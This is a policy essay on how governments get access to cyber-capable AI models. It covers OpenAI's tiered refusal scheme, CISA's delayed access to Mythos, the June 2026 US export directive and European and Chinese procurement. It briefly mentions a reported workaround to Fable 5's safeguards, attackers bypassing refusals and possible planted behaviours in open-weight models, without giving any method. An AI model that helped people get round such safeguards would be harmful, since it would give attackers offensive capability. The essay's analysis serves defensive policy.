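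OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5.5, which it released to the public in April. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a scheme that mainly controls which users get fewer refusals. An ordinary user who asks for a working exploit for a published flaw gets a refusal or a safer alternative, such as a tool that checks for the affected version. A vetted defender gets the exploit and can test it against a deliberately vulnerable program, but the model refuses if the defender asks to try it on a live website. A smaller group with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber can also test exploits on live websites, subject to stronger identity checks and monitoring.

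OpenAI says it meant GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than the public GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. People outside its scheme could therefore use GPT-5.5 to review their code, whereas people outside Anthropic's Glasswing could not use Mythos at all. But an attacker who gets past the public model's refusals has nearly the same capabilities as OpenAI's vetted users. Anthropic's approach initially kept more from attackers, but it also left more defenders without help. Under either approach, the company cannot know what an approved user will later do with a finding.

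### The NSA had Mythos while CISA did not

In April 2026 Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that CISA had no access to Mythos Preview. CISA helps protect civilian agencies and advises the companies that run power plants, banks and other essential services. Other sources had told Axios that the NSA was already using the model. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, and the Commerce Department's AI centre was reportedly testing it.

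Nobody has publicly explained the gap. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and the president had proposed cutting up to $707 million from its budget, so it may have had little capacity to arrange access. Approval procedures may also have slowed civilian agencies. On 14 May, a White House budget official said the government's chief information officer was trying to move frontier models more quickly through FedRAMP, the security approval process for cloud services (MeriTalk, *Federal Officials*). The NSA's access is more surprising than CISA's lack of it, because the NSA's parent department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

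CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, about nine weeks after the launch, according to two people cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The White House had not yet clearly told the agency how to use the model. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 11 June that officials had considered having CISA use the model to scan other agencies' networks.

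By early July CISA was using Mythos to search government code. NDTV's *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*, a Reuters story, attributes this to three unnamed people and identifies the team as Attack Surface Evaluation, which runs security assessments and hacking exercises across government. Two of the three said the search had found a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how serious these were or how much code the team had covered, so the report doesn't show how much safer the government became.

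### Should civilian defenders get access as early as offensive units?

A government could prevent a repeat by requiring that its civilian defenders receive a model no later than any unit that conducts offensive operations. Senator Warner's bill, for example, would give the NSA access 21 days before a model's release, and Congress could require that CISA get access on the same date.

The main argument for the rule is that the two agencies have different reasons to search for flaws. The NSA may want to keep a flaw secret and use it. CISA has no hacking operations that would benefit from secrecy, so it would want the flaw fixed. If only the NSA has the model, civilian agencies depend on it to share what it finds, and on an equities process that was not designed for large numbers of flaws. The rule would also give CISA time to prepare advice for hospitals and utilities before criminals get a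 comparable model.

The usual objection is that each additional user makes a leak more likely. The Discord group that reached Mythos in April got in through a contractor's access. Suppose each organisation has a 1 per cent chance each year of letting an outsider use its account, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such breach among n organisations is

1 − 0.99^n

If each organisation with access had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the model, an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. Adding CISA as the 201st would raise it by only about 0.1 percentage points, though CISA might be a more attractive target than most companies. Even so, once a supplier has admitted 200 organisations, the risk of a leak is a weak reason to exclude the agency responsible for civilian networks.

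CISA could also reduce the risk by limiting direct access to its own hacking team and sending other federal agencies only finished results, such as patches and alerts. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for commercial customers. The combined list of unrepaired flaws in federal systems would still need strong protection.

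Equal access would not give CISA equal capacity to confirm findings and make sure other agencies fix them. CISA has lost a third of its staff, and it may gain more from rehiring some of those people than from receiving the next model three weeks earlier.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

In early June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public model built on the same system as Mythos 5 but with strong cyber safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, in any country, use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

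The order was directed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American companies and some NSA analysts. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including the older Mythos Preview, which CISA had just received.

The letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews. The immediate cause seems to have been a way around Fable's safeguards, reportedly found by Amazon researchers. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that officials may have feared a China-linked group would use the workaround to reach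 Mythos's capabilities, but only anonymous sources support this.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The method had uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its description is accurate, the government treated a request that defenders make every day as evidence of a dangerous leak.

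The legal basis was also unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two authorities in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The law firm describes three departures from earlier practice:

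- The department appeared to treat an AI model itself, not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- It treated remote use of the model as an export, although its own advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had generally excluded remote access to cloud software.
- It used a regulation about particular countries to restrict foreigners from every country.

Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power. An 18 June letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public-notice process in the 2018 act. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the order. The government withdrew the controls within weeks, and the public record contains no ruling on whether they were lawful.

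Access returned in two stages, beginning on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The State of AI, citing Reuters, puts the list at more than 100 companies and institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI said it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the US government (Fortune, 2026). For a few days, the US government helped decide who could use the newest cyber-capable models from both leading developers.

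On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and users regained access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security problems and fix them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about any malicious use it found. These duties are reasonable, but the government could have asked for them without shutting down the service for 18 days.

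A nationality rule would also do little to stop foreign intelligence services. The suspected Chinese state hackers who misused Claude Code in 2025 were already barred from it. The rule mainly affected foreign users who were honest about who they were, including allies. Anthropic's newer identity checks might let it carry out a narrower order next time, at least for vetted organisations. Tech Policy Press called export controls a "blunt tool" for this purpose, and the 26 June list shows that officials had a more precise one.

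### Britain and the European Union

Britain has had earlier access than most countries because its AI Security Institute employs people who can test frontier models, which developers want. Anthropic had them attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. British intelligence officials say they can use Mythos through the institute. The institute also publishes assessments with information that other governments could not easily produce themselves.

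But this access depends on the goodwill of both Anthropic, which can stop sharing models before release, and the US government, which can forbid it to share them. Mayer Brown describes the June licence requirement as covering every foreign person regardless of country, so Britain got no exception for its alliance with the United States or its testing work. The US government still shares some findings directly, as when it briefed Britain in December on the cryptographic weaknesses. Such briefings help Britain fix known problems but don't enable British staff to search for new ones.

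The European Union has more legal power over AI companies than Britain does, but a less direct route to using their models for defence. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The Commission can use this power to check compliance and investigate serious risks, but not to run the model on its own networks or share it with national cyber agencies. Glasswing's June expansion reached more than 15 countries, but Anthropic withheld the names, so the announcement does not show which European public bodies, if any, gained access.

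The act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a defence ministry buys a specially tuned model for its cyber command, the act's rules on testing, record-keeping and human oversight do not apply, so such rules have to come from national law and the purchase contract. A civilian agency that uses a similar system to protect hospitals cannot rely on the exclusion in the same way. This is awkward because the military version may refuse fewer requests and have access to more sensitive data. Member states wanted to keep control of their own security, which is a good reason to leave these rules to national parliaments, but it does not justify having no rules.

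The June shut-off strengthened the case for European alternatives. The State of AI reports that companies in finance, healthcare and infrastructure lost access to the models overnight, and that European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty". Before the G7 summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shut-off as a warning about relying too much on American technology.

### France and China buy at home

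France has gone further than most European countries in buying from a domestic supplier. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a developer based in Paris. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement, which lets the armed forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control.

An American export order could not switch off a model that already runs on French computers. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so the ministry could keep using those even if the company failed or changed owners. But Mistral's models have trailed the best American ones, and no public test shows that they can find vulnerabilities as well as Mythos. France may therefore have secure control over a model that misses flaws its adversaries can find, and it would still depend on American chips to train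 a better one.

China's military has less choice, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China. Most public evidence about what the military buys comes from its tenders, which are notices inviting companies to bid. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen tenders from the People's Liberation Army that year mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, while one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

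Tenders are good evidence that Chinese forces are interested in domestic models, but they don't show whether a supplier delivered what a unit wanted or whether it worked, so they are poor evidence of how well the models perform in cyber operations. They are also poor evidence of how widely Chinese forces use the models, because a unit with its own computers could download DeepSeek or Qwen for free, and the most sensitive purchases are unlikely to appear in public notices.

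Chinese researchers have also used American open weights. In 2024 Reuters found that a team including members of the army's main research academy had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not stop anyone who had already downloaded the model.

### Buying abroad, building at home or using open weights

A government without a leading developer of its own can combine these options, and each has a different weakness.

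| | Capability | Control | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying from a foreign supplier | The best available, when the supplier and its government allow it | The supplier sets the terms, and its government can end access | The supplier may see prompts and code, unless the buyer runs its own copy |
| Building at home | Depends on the country's developers, and is usually lower outside the United States and China | Domestic law governs the supplier | Sensitive data can stay in the country, but the weights need protection from thieves |
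| Running open weights | Less than a year behind the best models in mid-2026 | Nobody can withdraw the model, but the agency must maintain and adapt it | Prompts stay inside, but adversaries can study the same model for weaknesses |

An agency that uses an open-weight model still has to trust the developer, and if the model is Chinese, the agency has to take seriously the possibility that the developer planted a behaviour in it. The agency can at least test the model for as long as it likes without the developer knowing which tests it runs.

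The June shut-off is a weaker argument against buying abroad than it first appears. Suppose a foreign model finds 1,200 serious flaws a year in a government's software and an open-weight model finds 720. If the foreign model is unavailable for 18 days, the government loses about 59 findings. Switching entirely to the open model to avoid such interruptions would lose 480 a year. Keeping the open model ready as a substitute would recover about 35 of the 59 and require little more than computers and some practice.

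These figures are invented and give every day equal weight, but a supplier's government is most likely to restrict a model during a crisis, when the buyer needs it most. The restriction might also last for years. A government should practise with its substitute in advance and avoid making any essential task depend on a model that only a foreign company can run.

An agency can also divide the work by sensitivity. When it uses a foreign model to search for flaws in a public program such as nginx, the supplier learns little that it could not find out for itself. When the agency searches the code of its own air-defence system, the supplier may receive both the code and a list of its flaws. For that work, a less capable model on the agency's own computers is the better choice, unless the supplier will provide a copy that runs there without sending data back.
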